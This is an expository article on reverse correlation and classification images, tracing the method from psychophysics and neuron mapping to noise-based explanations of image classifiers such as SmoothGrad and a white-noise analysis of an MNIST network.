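# Reverse correlation with random input perturbations for finding the features a neural network relies on

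## How reverse correlation works and where it came from

Reverse correlation is a method for estimating what a system responds to, whether that system is a neuron, a person or an artificial neural network. An experimenter randomly varies the input many times, records each response, and then works out which variations went with which responses. Physiologists and psychologists developed the method from the 1960s onwards. Other researchers have since applied it to deep neural networks because it requires no knowledge of the system's internal workings.

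Smith, Gosselin and Schyns published one of the simplest versions of reverse correlation in 2012. Each picture in their experiment was a grid of small squares, and for every trial a computer made each square black or white at random. Noise in which every pixel varies independently and with the same variance is called white noise. The experimenters told five volunteers that half of the pictures contained a hidden face and asked them to pick those out. None of the pictures contained a face. According to Discover, each volunteer judged more than 10,000 pictures, taking about a second for each, and together they reported a face in 44% of them. All five were shocked when they learned the truth at the end.

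The experimenters then sorted each volunteer's pictures into two piles, "face" and "no face", averaged each pile square by square, and subtracted one average from the other. This difference in average noise between the two responses, shown as a picture, is called a classification image. If the volunteers had pressed keys at random, as Cogsci.nl points out, both averages would have been the same even grey and the difference would have been blank. Instead, each volunteer's image showed the rough outline of a face.

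Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, explain this outcome by a match between the noise and memory. A volunteer looking for a face expects dark and light parts in certain places. By chance, some pictures match that expectation slightly better than others, and a small match is enough to tip the answer towards "face". Suppose that one square lies where the volunteer expects an eye. It might be black in 52% of the "face" pictures and in 49% of the others. Nobody could notice this in a single picture, but over 10,000 trials chance alone typically moves such a difference by only about one percentage point, so a gap of three points stands out, especially if neighbouring squares differ in the same direction. A square that plays no part in the decision is black about equally often in both sets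 of pictures, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Researchers describe such an observer by a template, which is the pattern of weights they assume the observer uses to sum up the input before deciding.

In an ordinary perception experiment, the experimenter decides in advance which stimuli belong to which category, presents them, and measures the responses. In reverse correlation, the experimenter starts from the responses and looks for what the stimuli had in common. This is how psychologists now understand the word "reverse", but the name came from physiology, where it had a more literal meaning.

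### Neurons and tones

To find out what drives a visual neuron, a physiologist can show the animal a randomly flickering pattern and record the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal. Spikes are sparse, so looking only at the stretch of stimulus just before each one saves a lot of calculation. The average of those stretches, called the spike-triggered average, estimates the neuron's receptive field, which is the part of the visual scene, and the arrangement of light within it, that the neuron responds to. De Boer and Kuyper wrote about "triggered correlation" in 1968, Marmarelis and Naka used white noise on a chain of neurons in 1972, and later physiologists mapped cells in the retina and visual cortex this way.

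The justification came from engineering. Using a theory that goes back to Volterra and Wiener, engineers describe an unknown system as a sum of simpler ones. The first treats each point of the input separately, the second treats points in pairs, and so on. With white noise as the input, they can estimate these parts from inputs and outputs alone. The spike-triggered average and the classification image both correspond to only the first part, which remains a limitation of the method.

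In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people report, the method began in studies of hearing. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recalls starting in 1965 as a graduate student looking for a thesis topic. His supervisors suggested that he tape-record a standard experiment, in which a listener says whether a faint tone is present in noise, and search the recordings for what had prompted the answers. The tone was too faint for him to find on the digitised tapes. He narrowed the band of the noise, played the same tape repeatedly to get an average rating for each sound, and reduced each sound to the energy that passed through a filter tuned to the tone. The output of very narrow filters agreed best with the listener's ratings on trials with a tone, but wider filters agreed best on trials with noise alone, so the listener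 could not have been using one fixed filter.

In 1971, Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds, so they knew exactly what noise was present on every trial. They used regression to relate the energy at each frequency to the ratings. Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025), who describe a software toolbox for such experiments in *FastACI*, credit the two with the first use of reverse correlation in this field. The largest weight fell on the frequency of the tone. Frequencies just above and below it received negative weights, so extra energy there made listeners less inclined to report a tone. A further experiment in 1975 added time to the analysis and found negative weights immediately before the tone as well. Listeners seem to have been judging how much the tone stood out from its surroundings rather than how much energy there was at its pitch.

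Two decades later, in 1996, Ahumada tried the method on vision. The observer saw two short lines side by side and had to say whether the right one was level with the left or one pixel higher. Ahumada served as an observer himself and completed 1,600 trials. Because there were two possible stimuli and two possible answers, he sorted the noise into four groups instead of two. He noticed that the averages from the wrong answers were clearer than those from the right ones. In a later analysis, he explained that when errors are rare, it takes more extreme noise to cause one, so the noise on those trials carries a stronger trace of the template.

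A perfect observer in this task would look only at the right-hand line, since the left one never moves, but the classification image had weights on both sides. Ahumada's explanation is that an observer who is unsure exactly where the lines are on the screen has to compare one with the other. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada later reanalyzed data from this type of task and could reject the best linear template, even when they fitted a separate one to each observer. A classification image can therefore be clear and informative even when the model behind it is wrong in a way the image does not reveal.

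The method came out of a hearing laboratory, but vision researchers adopted it far more widely, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. They used it to study illusory contours and the detection of faint patches of contrast, among other things. By the time of Murray's review, *Classification images* (2011), it was a common tool in visual psychophysics. The review covers fifteen years of refinements, including statistical tests for the images and ways to build prior assumptions into the estimate so that there is less to estimate.

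### A letter and a smile in pure noise

Apart from the hidden face, the experiments described so far had a real signal on at least some trials. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003) reports two experiments that used white noise with no signal. Observers looked for the letter S in one and for a smile on a face in the other, and they firmly believed that they had seen what they were looking for. Since the noise contained neither, any consistent pattern in the answers had to come from the observers. Gosselin and Schyns used reverse correlation and some further computation to produce pictures of the S and the smile that they believed the observers held in memory. The 2012 search for a whole face continued this work.

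Other researchers adapted the design. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues asked sixteen observers to detect a face in 400 patterns of pure noise, each 32 by 43 pixels, while recording the electrical activity of their brains. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, had hundreds of people rate 480 noise images each in a single session and analysed the false detections of faces and letters. Dividing the trials among many people means that no participant has to complete 10,000, but the pooled image is an average and may not match any one person's template.

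In all these studies, people who are told that half the pictures contain a face probably feel obliged to say "face" about half the time. This pressure affects how often they say yes, but it does not by itself determine which pictures they say yes to. Answers given without regard to the picture make the classification image fainter but don't change its shape. A more difficult problem is that whoever inspects the classification image may see a face that isn't there. Gosselin and Schyns note that people readily see faces in clouds and in blots on a wall, and it is easy to do the same with a blurry classification image. This is a strong reason to use statistical tests as well as visual inspection.

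The other difficulty is that, with noise alone, each participant typically has to complete thousands of trials before anything meaningful appears. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes the usual remedy, which is to add the noise to a base image, such as a blurred face, that stays the same on every trial. This reduces the number of trials to several hundred. However, the experiment then explores only variations on that image, so a participant whose idea of the category looks quite different has little chance to express it.

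### From human observers to image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness or colour of each pixel, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training sets the weights, often many millions of them, by repeatedly adjusting them on pictures with known labels. Anyone who has the network can read every weight, but can't tell from reading them why a certain photograph scored high for "dog".

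An experimenter can treat such a program exactly as Smith and colleagues treated their volunteers. The procedure needs only the inputs and outputs, so it works the same way on any classifier, including one available only as an online service. The toolbox that Osses and colleagues describe can run the same experiment on human or artificial listeners. A network is also faster, since a million pictures at a second each would take a person more than eleven days without sleep, while a modest image network can classify them in well under a day on a single graphics processor.

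Networks are convenient to test for two other reasons. A standard image classifier ordinarily returns the same scores for the same picture every time, whereas people classify the same noisy picture differently on different occasions, and Ahumada's analysis has to include a term for this internal noise. A network also gives a graded score, which carries more information per trial than a volunteer's yes or no. With full access to the weights, an experimenter can also calculate directly how a tiny change to each pixel of a given picture would alter a score. Reverse correlation makes larger changes and averages over many of them. It appeals to researchers who want to compare networks with people because they can give both the same test.

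An experimenter can randomly vary an image in three ways. The first is to show noise, either alone or added to a base image, and relate each pixel's brightness to the response. The second is to hide parts of the image. In the Bubbles method, for example, the picture is visible only through a few randomly placed, soft-edged holes, and the experimenter relates the positions of the holes to correct responses. The third is to use a generative parametric model, a program that makes images from named, separately adjustable quantities such as the 3D shape and skin texture of a face, and relate those quantities to the response.

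Schyns and colleagues favour the last of these for realistic images. The features of natural pictures are dense clusters of related pixels, and independent pixel noise will almost never produce such a cluster by chance in the time a human participant can spare. They concede that the answers then depend on the model that generates the images.

All three forms aim to find diagnostic features, which are properties of the input whose variation changes the system's response in a given task. Which features are diagnostic depends on the task as well as the picture. In an example from Schyns and colleagues, the coarse layout of a photograph is enough to identify it as a street, but naming the make of a parked car in the same photograph depends on fine local detail. A feature can be visible in every picture of a category and still not be diagnostic if the system's response does not depend on it.

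Showing that a network responds to a pattern therefore doesn't show that the pattern resembles the category. The ghostly faces and the letter S make the two easy to confuse, because in those cases the classification image happened to look like what people were searching for. In Ahumada's analysis, the best template for telling two known patterns apart in white noise is the difference between them, so an ideal observer deciding between an O and a Q would give weight only to the tail of the Q, and the resulting classification image would look like a short stroke. Osses and colleagues mention the view that a classification image is best regarded as a descriptive statistic, like a mean or a median, which summarises the data without implying that the observer has a picture in their head. The same caution applies to a classifier whose score for "ship" rises whenever the bottom of the picture turns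 blue. Blue at the bottom is a diagnostic feature for that classifier, even if nobody shown the classification image would take it for a ship.

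## What the regression on noise estimates, and when it returns nothing

If an observer is simple enough, the subtraction that produces a classification image recovers the observer's template exactly, up to scale, given enough trials. The arithmetic for this case also gives the number of trials needed and helps explain what the method returns for a deep network.

The observer's template is a list w with one weight per pixel. The noise on a trial is a list n with one number per pixel, positive where the noise brightens the picture and negative where it darkens it. The observer multiplies each pixel's noise by its weight and adds up the products. This sum, written w·n, measures how closely the noise matches the template, and the observer says yes when the sum is above zero and no otherwise. *Optimal methods for calculating classification images* (Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, 2002) describes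 this kind of matching, possibly disturbed by noise inside the observer, as a common model of how people detect faint signals.

If the noise is white and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the template is scaled to length 1 (its squared weights add up to 1), then the match w·n is also Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The upper half of this distribution averages √(2/π)σ, or about 0.8σ, so the match averages about 0.8σ on yes trials and about −0.8σ on no trials.

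Any noise picture n splits into (w·n)w, which is the amount of template it contains, and a remainder that doesn't affect the answer. With Gaussian white noise, the remainder is statistically independent of the match, so it averages zero on both yes and no trials. The mean noise is therefore about 0.8σw on yes trials and −0.8σw on no trials. The classification image is the difference between these means, about 1.6σw, which is the template multiplied by a constant.

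We can check this by hand with a row of four pixels and an observer who looks for light on the left and dark on the right, with w = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. Each squared weight is a quarter, so the length of w is 1. If the noise on one trial is (0.5, −0.2, 1.1, −0.9)σ, the match is (0.5 − 0.2 − 1.1 + 0.9)σ/2 = 0.05σ. This is positive, so the observer says yes, even though the brightest pixel is on the side that should be dark. Over many trials, these chance effects average out. The first pixel averages 0.4σ on yes trials and −0.4σ on no trials, a difference of 0.8σ. The classification image is (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8)σ, which has the right sign at every pixel.

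### The cost in trials

With a limited number of trials, N, some noise remains after averaging. If half the answers are yes, each average covers N/2 trials and is typically off by σ√(2/N) at each pixel. The difference between the two averages is off by about 2σ/√N. If all d pixels matter equally, each weight has magnitude 1/√d, so the true value at each pixel of the classification image has magnitude 1.6σ/√d. Dividing this by the error gives a signal-to-noise ratio per pixel of about 0.8√(N/d). The σ cancels, so stronger noise does not improve this ratio for this observer.

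To reach a ratio of 4, the experimenter needs about 25 trials per pixel value. A 28×28 image, the size of the handwritten digits often used to test small classifiers, has 784 pixel values and needs about 20,000 trials. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for object classifiers, has 150,528 and needs about 3.8 million. Even so, chance alone pushes about one value in 16,000 that far from zero, which produces about one false result for every twenty small images and nine or ten for each large image.

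Few observers weight every pixel equally. If only k pixels matter, each has a larger weight, 1/√k, and 25 trials per relevant pixel are enough to bring it to a ratio of 4, however many irrelevant pixels there are. A template confined to 100 pixels would therefore need only 2,500 trials. In a large colour image, however, the experimenter has to raise the threshold to about 5.1 to exclude pixels that would pass by chance, which increases the number of trials to about 4,100. Coarser noise also reduces the number of trials needed. If every 4×4 block of pixels has a single value in each colour, d falls from 150,528 to 9,408 and the number of trials from 3.8 million to 235,000, but the experiment can no longer detect anything finer than a block.

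The method needs more trials when one response is rare. Suppose the observer says yes only to the strongest matches, which make up 1% of trials. The noise on those trials resembles the template more closely, as it did on Ahumada's errors, and the difference between the yes and no averages rises from 1.6σw to 2.7σw. But the yes average is very noisy because it comes from so few trials, and a ratio of 4 now takes about 220 trials per pixel, nine times as many as when the answers are evenly split. Only about two of those 220 are yes trials, compared with twelve or thirteen of the 25 needed with an even split. For tasks with two stimuli, Ahumada recommends subtracting the averages for each stimulus separately and then combining the results with suitable weights. Weighting cannot help if a network never gives a certain answer to noise, because there are then no trials to average for that answer.

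A graded score avoids this problem. If a network's score is w·n, the experimenter can multiply the noise on each trial by the score and average the products, and about 16 trials per pixel then give a ratio of 4. Noise inside the observer increases the number of trials needed. If it is as strong as the variation in the match, it doubles that number but leaves the shape of the classification image unchanged.

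Physiologists also need more data as the stimulus gains dimensions. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) gives the angle between the estimated and true templates as proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of stimulus dimensions and N is the number of spikes. It reports that experiments on the primary visual cortex typically needed at least 100 spikes per dimension. This suggests that the figure of 25 trials per pixel, which assumes a perfectly linear observer with no internal noise, may be too low in practice.

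### The average slope

A deep network is not a linear observer, because the effect of one pixel on its score depends on the others. Regression can still find the weighted sum of pixels that best predicts the network's responses. If the noise is Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that the regression weights equal the network's gradient averaged over the noisy images. The gradient has one slope per pixel, which measures how quickly the response changes as that pixel gets brighter.

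In symbols, write x for the base image, f for the network's response, ∇f for its gradient and E for an average over the noise. Then, for white noise,

cov(n, f(x + n)) = σ² E[∇f(x + n)].

The left side is the covariance between the noise at each pixel and the response, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Dividing it by the noise variance σ² gives the regression weights.

To prove this for one pixel, let p(n) be the height of the bell curve at n. Its slope is p′(n) = −(n/σ²)p(n), so n·p(n) = −σ²p′(n). The covariance is the integral of n·f(x + n)·p(n), which equals −σ² times the integral of f(x + n)·p′(n). Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and reverses the sign, which leaves σ² times the integral of f′(x + n)·p(n), or σ² times the average slope of f. The boundary terms vanish because the bell curve falls to zero faster than any ordinary response grows. With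 more pixels, the same step applies to each one in turn.

For a linear observer, the gradient is w everywhere, so its average is also w. A network's gradient can vary from one noisy image to another, and gradients that point in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

A map of the gradient at a single picture, calculated directly from the network's weights, is usually speckled and hard to read. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov and colleagues proposed adding noise to the picture many times, calculating the gradient map each time, and averaging the maps. By Stein's lemma, the averaged map approaches the one that reverse correlation would produce with the same picture and noise. Averaging gradients is much quicker because each gradient calculation gives a slope for every pixel, while each reverse correlation trial gives only a single response.

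*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) makes this connection explicit. It compares SmoothGrad with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to a system's responses to altered copies of the input. The paper proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME called C-LIME both converge to the covariance formula above as the number of samples grows. The result does not cover LIME as most people use it, because C-LIME draws its samples from a Gaussian distribution, weights them equally, and fits only a linear model. C-LIME also omits the penalty that LIME uses to keep explanations short and the step in which LIME sorts each variable into ranges.

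Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on three small classifiers, each with ten units per hidden layer. One separated two clusters of simulated points, another predicted bankruptcies among Polish companies, and the third predicted whether a visit to an online shop would end in a purchase. The explanations from SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly matched after about 100 samples. None of the classifiers had more than fifteen inputs, so this number is a poor guide to how many samples images require. The theoretical bounds are a better guide. The number of samples sufficient for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of d. The number for C-LIME grows roughly linearly, as d times its logarithm, because C-LIME uses only the classifier's responses and not its gradients.

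Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for any function that has a slope almost everywhere, provided that the average size of the slope is finite. This condition is too weak. A hard yes-or-no output meets it, but the equality fails. The output's slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary between the two answers, so SmoothGrad would return a blank map, but the covariance is not zero because brighter noise in the right places still produces more yes answers. The integration by parts fails at the jump. The equality holds for network scores that change continuously, as they usually do, even if they have corners.

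The regression weights equal the gradient, with respect to the base image, of the response averaged over the noise. This holds whether or not the original response has jumps. For the yes-or-no observer, the averaged response is the probability of yes, which rises smoothly as the base image comes to resemble the template. Reverse correlation can therefore recover a template from an online service that returns only labels, even though the gradient of a label is useless.

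### A squared response

Suppose the response is (w·n)², the square of the match. It depends on the noise only through the match with the template, yet every regression weight is zero. Each noise picture n is as likely as its negative −n, which has light and dark exchanged, and both give the same response, so they cancel in the average. Stein's lemma gives the same result, because the gradient is 2(w·n)w and w·n averages to zero. More trials only bring the estimate closer to zero.

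Complex cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bar or edge of a certain orientation whether it is lighter or darker than its surroundings. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an idealised complex cell that squares the input's match to each of two templates and adds the results. They showed it 50,000 random patterns of 48 values each and recorded 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average had no visible structure.

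To recover the template, the experimenter has to look at pairs of pixels. For each pair, multiply the two noise values together, weight the product by the response and average over trials. With the squared response, the averages for all pairs form the table

σ⁴I + 2σ⁴wwᵀ,

where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and wwᵀ has the product of the weights of pixels i and j in row i, column j. The σ⁴I part would be there even if the response had nothing to do with the noise, because it is just the average response, σ², times the ordinary variance of the pixels, also σ². Subtracting it leaves 2σ⁴wwᵀ.

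For the four-pixel template, every entry in this remaining table is either σ⁴/2 or −σ⁴/2. An entry is positive when its two pixels are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so any row reproduces the template up to scale and sign. The sign cannot be recovered because the response does not depend on it.

Physiologists call this approach spike-triggered covariance. They look for directions (patterns of weights like w) along which the noise before a spike varies more or less than the noise in general. These are the eigenvectors of the table with unusually large or small eigenvalues. For the squared response, the weighted noise has a variance of 3σ² along w and σ² along every direction at right angles to it. In the simulated complex cell, two directions stood out from the other 46, and together they accounted for both of its templates. Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) applied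 this kind of analysis to recordings from complex cells in cats shown random bar patterns, in *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*.

The regression weights give the average slope of the response, and the covariance gives its average curvature. The covariance table has about 308,000 distinct entries for a 28×28 image, which is manageable, but over 11 billion for a 224×224 colour image. For large images, an experimenter would in practice have to use coarser noise or examine a small region.

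The experimenter also needs to know which directions could have arisen by chance. Schwartz and colleagues shift the spikes in time relative to the stimuli, which destroys any relation between them, and repeat the analysis 1,000 times. They accept a direction only if its variance falls outside the range found in the shifted data. For a network, the experimenter can shuffle the responses among the trials instead.

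The covariance can also reveal nothing. Suppose a unit responds when the product of the noise at three pixels is positive. No single pixel or pair of pixels predicts its response, so both the average and the covariance miss it. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relations, would detect the squared response, but it would detect this one only if the experimenter considered all three pixels together. *What causes a neuron to spike?* (Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, 2003) states that with Gaussian noise, the number of directions in the covariance analysis equals the number on which the response depends. The three-pixel unit contradicts this. Schwartz and colleagues describe the number as a lower limit, while noting that most known nonlinearities in neurons affect the average or the variance. This is not guaranteed to hold for units in a trained network.

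### A pattern in any position

Many image classifiers apply the same small template at every position in a picture, which lets them respond to an edge or an ear wherever it appears but also spoils the noise average.

Consider a row of five pixels and a detector for a light pixel with a darker one to its right, which has the template (1, −1). The detector calculates the match in each of the four possible positions, ignores negative matches and adds up the positive ones. Each match is positive on half of the trials, so each position contributes half of its template to the average gradient. The four templates add up as follows:

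(1, −1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, −1).

Each inner pixel's weight cancels to zero because the pixel is on the light side of one position and the dark side of the next. The regression assigns weight only to the two ends of the row, so a reader would conclude that the detector compares the far left with the far right. If the five pixels formed a ring, all the weights would be zero.

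A template with only positive weights, such as one for a bright spot, instead produces a broad, even blur much larger than the spot, because its shifted copies overlap and add up. A detector that keeps only the best match has the same problem, because the average then weights each shifted template by how often its position gives the best match.

Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with four templates of different orientations. The cell responds to light in the right places but not to the reversed pattern, so its spike-triggered average is not blank. The average looks like a round spot with a surround and has no orientation, although each template does. The covariance analysis supplied three more patterns, which did not match the templates either. Together, the patterns from the two analyses span the right space, so some mixture of them reproduces each template, but the same is true of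 infinitely many other sets of templates.

The covariance is still negative for neighbouring pixels, which shows that the five-pixel detector responds to contrast between them, but not which side has to be light. To recover the template, an experimenter can make one position matter more than the others. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes an approach of this kind by Tjan and Nandy, called signal clamping, which analyses the noise that covered a real target on trials where the observer answered wrongly. In the five-pixel example, adding a strong light-dark pair at one position in the base image would keep the match there positive on nearly every trial. That position would then contribute its whole template to the average instead of half, and the extra half would be visible in the weights.

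### Noise that is not white or not Gaussian

White noise is mostly fine grain, so an experimenter may prefer smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together. The plain subtraction then gives a distorted result. Suppose an observer uses only the left of two pixels, so w = (1, 0), and the noise at the two pixels has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. On yes trials the right pixel also tends to be bright, because it is correlated with the left one. The classification image is therefore (1.6, 1.28), as if both pixels mattered.

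For correlated Gaussian noise, the covariance between noise and response is the average gradient multiplied by the noise's covariance table, usually written Σ. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, removes this distortion. In the example, it turns (1.6, 1.28) back into (1.6, 0). Statisticians call this correction whitening. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* applies it to the noise on each trial before averaging. The corrected image is an unbiased estimate of the template if the observer is linear, which the article calls a strong assumption. For a nonlinear network, the whitened estimate is the average gradient, and Agarwal and colleagues prove their theorem for correlated noise in this form.

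Whitening cannot restore information that the noise never provided. In the two-pixel example, the pixels rarely differ much, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a difference between them. Whitening divides by the small variance in that direction, which magnifies the error. If the noise has a hundredth of the normal variance in some direction, the error of the whitened estimate there is ten times as large. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* found that classification images were more variable in the conditions with stronger apodization, a form of filtering, and attributed this to instability from the inverse covariance.

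Non-Gaussian noise can cause errors that no number of trials will remove. Suppose an observer weights three pixels in the ratio 3:1:1. With Gaussian noise, the classification image has the same proportions. If each pixel is instead either black or white, written as −1 or 1, the two lighter-weighted pixels together contribute at most 2, which cannot outweigh the first pixel's 3. The first pixel therefore determines every answer, and the classification image gives the other two no weight. Schwartz and colleagues demonstrate similar distortions with sparse noise, where only one pixel changes at a time, and with noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

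With a single template, the spike-triggered average works if all noise patterns of the same overall strength are equally likely. The covariance analysis needs Gaussian noise. With black-and-white noise, a simulated cell with two suppressive templates appeared to have four, and the two false ones looked statistically significant. Schwartz and colleagues point out that such errors do not always occur and recommend repeating part of the experiment with Gaussian noise to check for them.

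All these results also assume that earlier trials do not affect the response. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall show that the method can fail badly when they do. They simulated a neuron that accumulates current, leaks some of it, and fires and resets to zero when the total reaches a threshold. A single curve describes how the neuron weights past current, but neither the spike-triggered average nor the covariance recovered it, because each spike erased the effect of earlier current. They recovered the curve only after restricting the analysis to spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence and accounting for the effect of the silence itself. A standard image classifier does not have this problem because it carries nothing over from one image to the next.

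### The base image and the size of the noise

An average gradient describes how a network behaves around one base image with one amount of noise. The choice of base image matters a great deal for a squared response, (w·x)², whose average gradient around a base image x is 2(w·x)w. If x contains the pattern, the result is the template, and if x contains the pattern with light and dark exchanged, the result is the template with its signs reversed. The result is blank only when x doesn't match the template in either direction, as with plain grey. A blank result on grey is therefore a reason to try again with a different base image.

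The size of the regression weights also depends on the size of the noise. Suppose a network switches from no to yes when the match reaches a threshold, and the base image falls 3 units short of it. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the network almost never outputs yes, and the weights are practically zero. The weights are largest when the standard deviation is 3, the same as the distance to the threshold, and they shrink again as stronger noise overwhelms the base image.

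More noise can also bring out a different feature. Let a network's response be w·x + 0.1 sin(100 v·x), where v is another pattern of length 1, at right angles to w. The sine term adds or subtracts at most 0.1, but it fluctuates rapidly. At a base image with v·x = 0, the slope is 10 along v and 1 along w, so a plain gradient map shows almost nothing but v. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the slopes of the sine term cancel almost completely, and the averaged map shows w. Both maps are correct, but the plain map describes the effect of an imperceptible change, while the averaged map describes the general trend over a wider range. Agarwal and colleagues give rapid fluctuations of this kind as a convincing explanation for the speckle in ordinary gradient maps. They also prove that a map can change less between similar pictures when the noise is larger, although it then describes a wider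 neighbourhood.

There is no single correct amount of noise. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review, reports that Smilkov and colleagues recommended setting SmoothGrad's noise to 10 to 20% of the difference between the darkest and brightest pixels. They chose this range because the maps looked sharper, which doesn't show that the maps describe the network accurately.

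Noise of this size can push pixels outside the valid brightness range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, this happens to a mid-grey pixel less than once in a thousand samples, but to a black pixel half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range values and puts their share at up to 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad with every noisy image kept within the range. This makes the noise on dark and bright pixels non-Gaussian, so Stein's lemma holds only approximately for them.

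Even noisy pictures with valid brightness values may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the network was trained on. The average gradient then includes slopes at pictures the network would never receive in use. Smilkov and colleagues also added noise during training, with a digit classifier and with Inception, an object classifier. *SmoothGrad* reports that this alone made the maps clearer, and that noise in both training and analysis gave the most coherent maps. But training with noise produces a different network, so a clearer map of the new network does not show which features the original one used.

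## White noise shown to digit and object classifiers

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) showed image classifiers pictures that contained only noise, like those shown to the hidden-face volunteers. They mainly studied a convolutional network, which applies the same small templates across the whole picture. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey 28×28 images, and it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. The network had about 430,000 weights, which was very small even in 2019.

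They generated a million white-noise images, grouped them by the digit the network assigned to each, and averaged the images in each group. Subtracting the mean of all the noise from a digit's average gives, up to scale, the classification image for that digit against the other nine. This replaces the subtraction of one average from the other used when there are only two possible answers.

The averages for 0 to 7 are easy to read as digits, although none of the million images contained a digit. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the average for 8, which it classified as a 2. They repeated the analysis with fewer images, and the digits began to show at about 10,000. This is the same order of magnitude as the 20,000 trials estimated earlier for an image of this size. Giving more weight to noise that the network classified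 confidently made little difference.

A further test used networks trained to separate just two digits, 1 from 7 or 5 from 6, and ran about ten million trials with mixtures of a real digit and noise. The template was clearest when the mixture contained some of the digit. Pure noise gave a fainter template that still resembled the one from mixtures that were 30% digit.

### Why most of the noise became an 8

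The network classified most of the noise as 8, so the ten piles were very uneven. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. A different explanation follows from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), which studies how a network's output changes as its input becomes less like the training data.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and usually adds a constant. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs fit the weights of the later layers poorly, so the weighted sums shrink and the constants dominate the output. The output then moves towards the answer that would be best on average if the network received no input. For a classifier trained on equally common classes, that answer gives every class nearly the same probability. Kang and colleagues saw this shift across eight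 datasets of images and text, and in a separate illustration with digits and small photographs under increasing rotation or noise. Some inputs, such as adversarial ones, were exceptions.

If all ten probabilities are nearly equal, a slight advantage in the constants is enough for one class to win almost every time. This could explain the 8s, but it is a conjecture, because Kang and colleagues measured how the probabilities move and did not examine which label wins on pure noise. Training the digit network several times from different random starting weights would help test it, since 8 should win after every training run if its shape is the cause, but another digit should sometimes win if the constants are.

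Whatever the cause, the uneven piles affect the averages. Let p_k be the share of the noise that the network assigns to digit k, and a_k the average of that pile after subtracting the mean of all the noise. The piles together contain all the noise, so Σ p_k a_k = 0, and therefore

a₈ = −(1/p₈) Σ p_k a_k, summed over the other nine digits.

The average for 8 is a negative of the other averages combined. If the network classified 80% of the noise images as 8, their average would be only a quarter as strong as the average of the remaining images. The class the network chooses most often has the most images to average, but its average has the least contrast. This may be why 8 is missing from the list of legible digits.

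### Legible averages and faithful ones

Borji and Lin tested how much information the averages carry by using them as templates to classify real digits. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten averages, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the digit with the largest sum. This classified 25.8% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance.

They did the same for logistic regression, which gives each digit one weight per pixel and chooses the digit with the largest weighted sum. It classified 92.46% of the test digits correctly. Its noise averages do not look like digits at all, but when used as templates, they were 47.6% accurate, nearly twice as accurate as the legible averages.

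Borji and Lin take the legible averages as a sign that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as human vision. The comparison with logistic regression gives this little support. The weights of logistic regression are known exactly, and they contain no digit-like template that the averages missed. A convolutional network also ties neighbouring pixels together, through its small templates and the pooling layers that merge nearby values, which tends to make its averages smoother and so easier for people to read. Averages from two other networks, one with a single hidden layer and no convolutions and one recurrent, didn't resemble digits either. How easily people can read an average is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully it describes the classifier.

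Logistic regression probably scores higher because its slopes are the same for noise as for digits. The convolutional network's slopes can differ between the two, and its averages describe only the slopes around noise.

Even for logistic regression, the averages differ from the weights. Borji and Lin also used the weights as templates, without the constants, and these scored 83.8%. The classifier labels a noise image 3 when the score for 3 is the highest of the ten, so the average for 3 reflects how its weights differ from those of the digits with the closest scores. Matching by the sum of products also favours strong averages, which makes a common answer such as 8 less likely to be chosen. More trials would not remove either problem.

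All these scores measure how often a template gives the correct label, but a test of fidelity has to measure how often it gives the same label as the network, including when the network is wrong. On clean test digits the two measures differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, because the network is right 99.2% of the time. But a template can agree with the network simply by classifying digits well. Borji and Lin averaged the training images of each digit and used these averages as templates, which scored 63.1%. Those templates must agree with the network on at least 62% of the test digits, although they were made without using the network.

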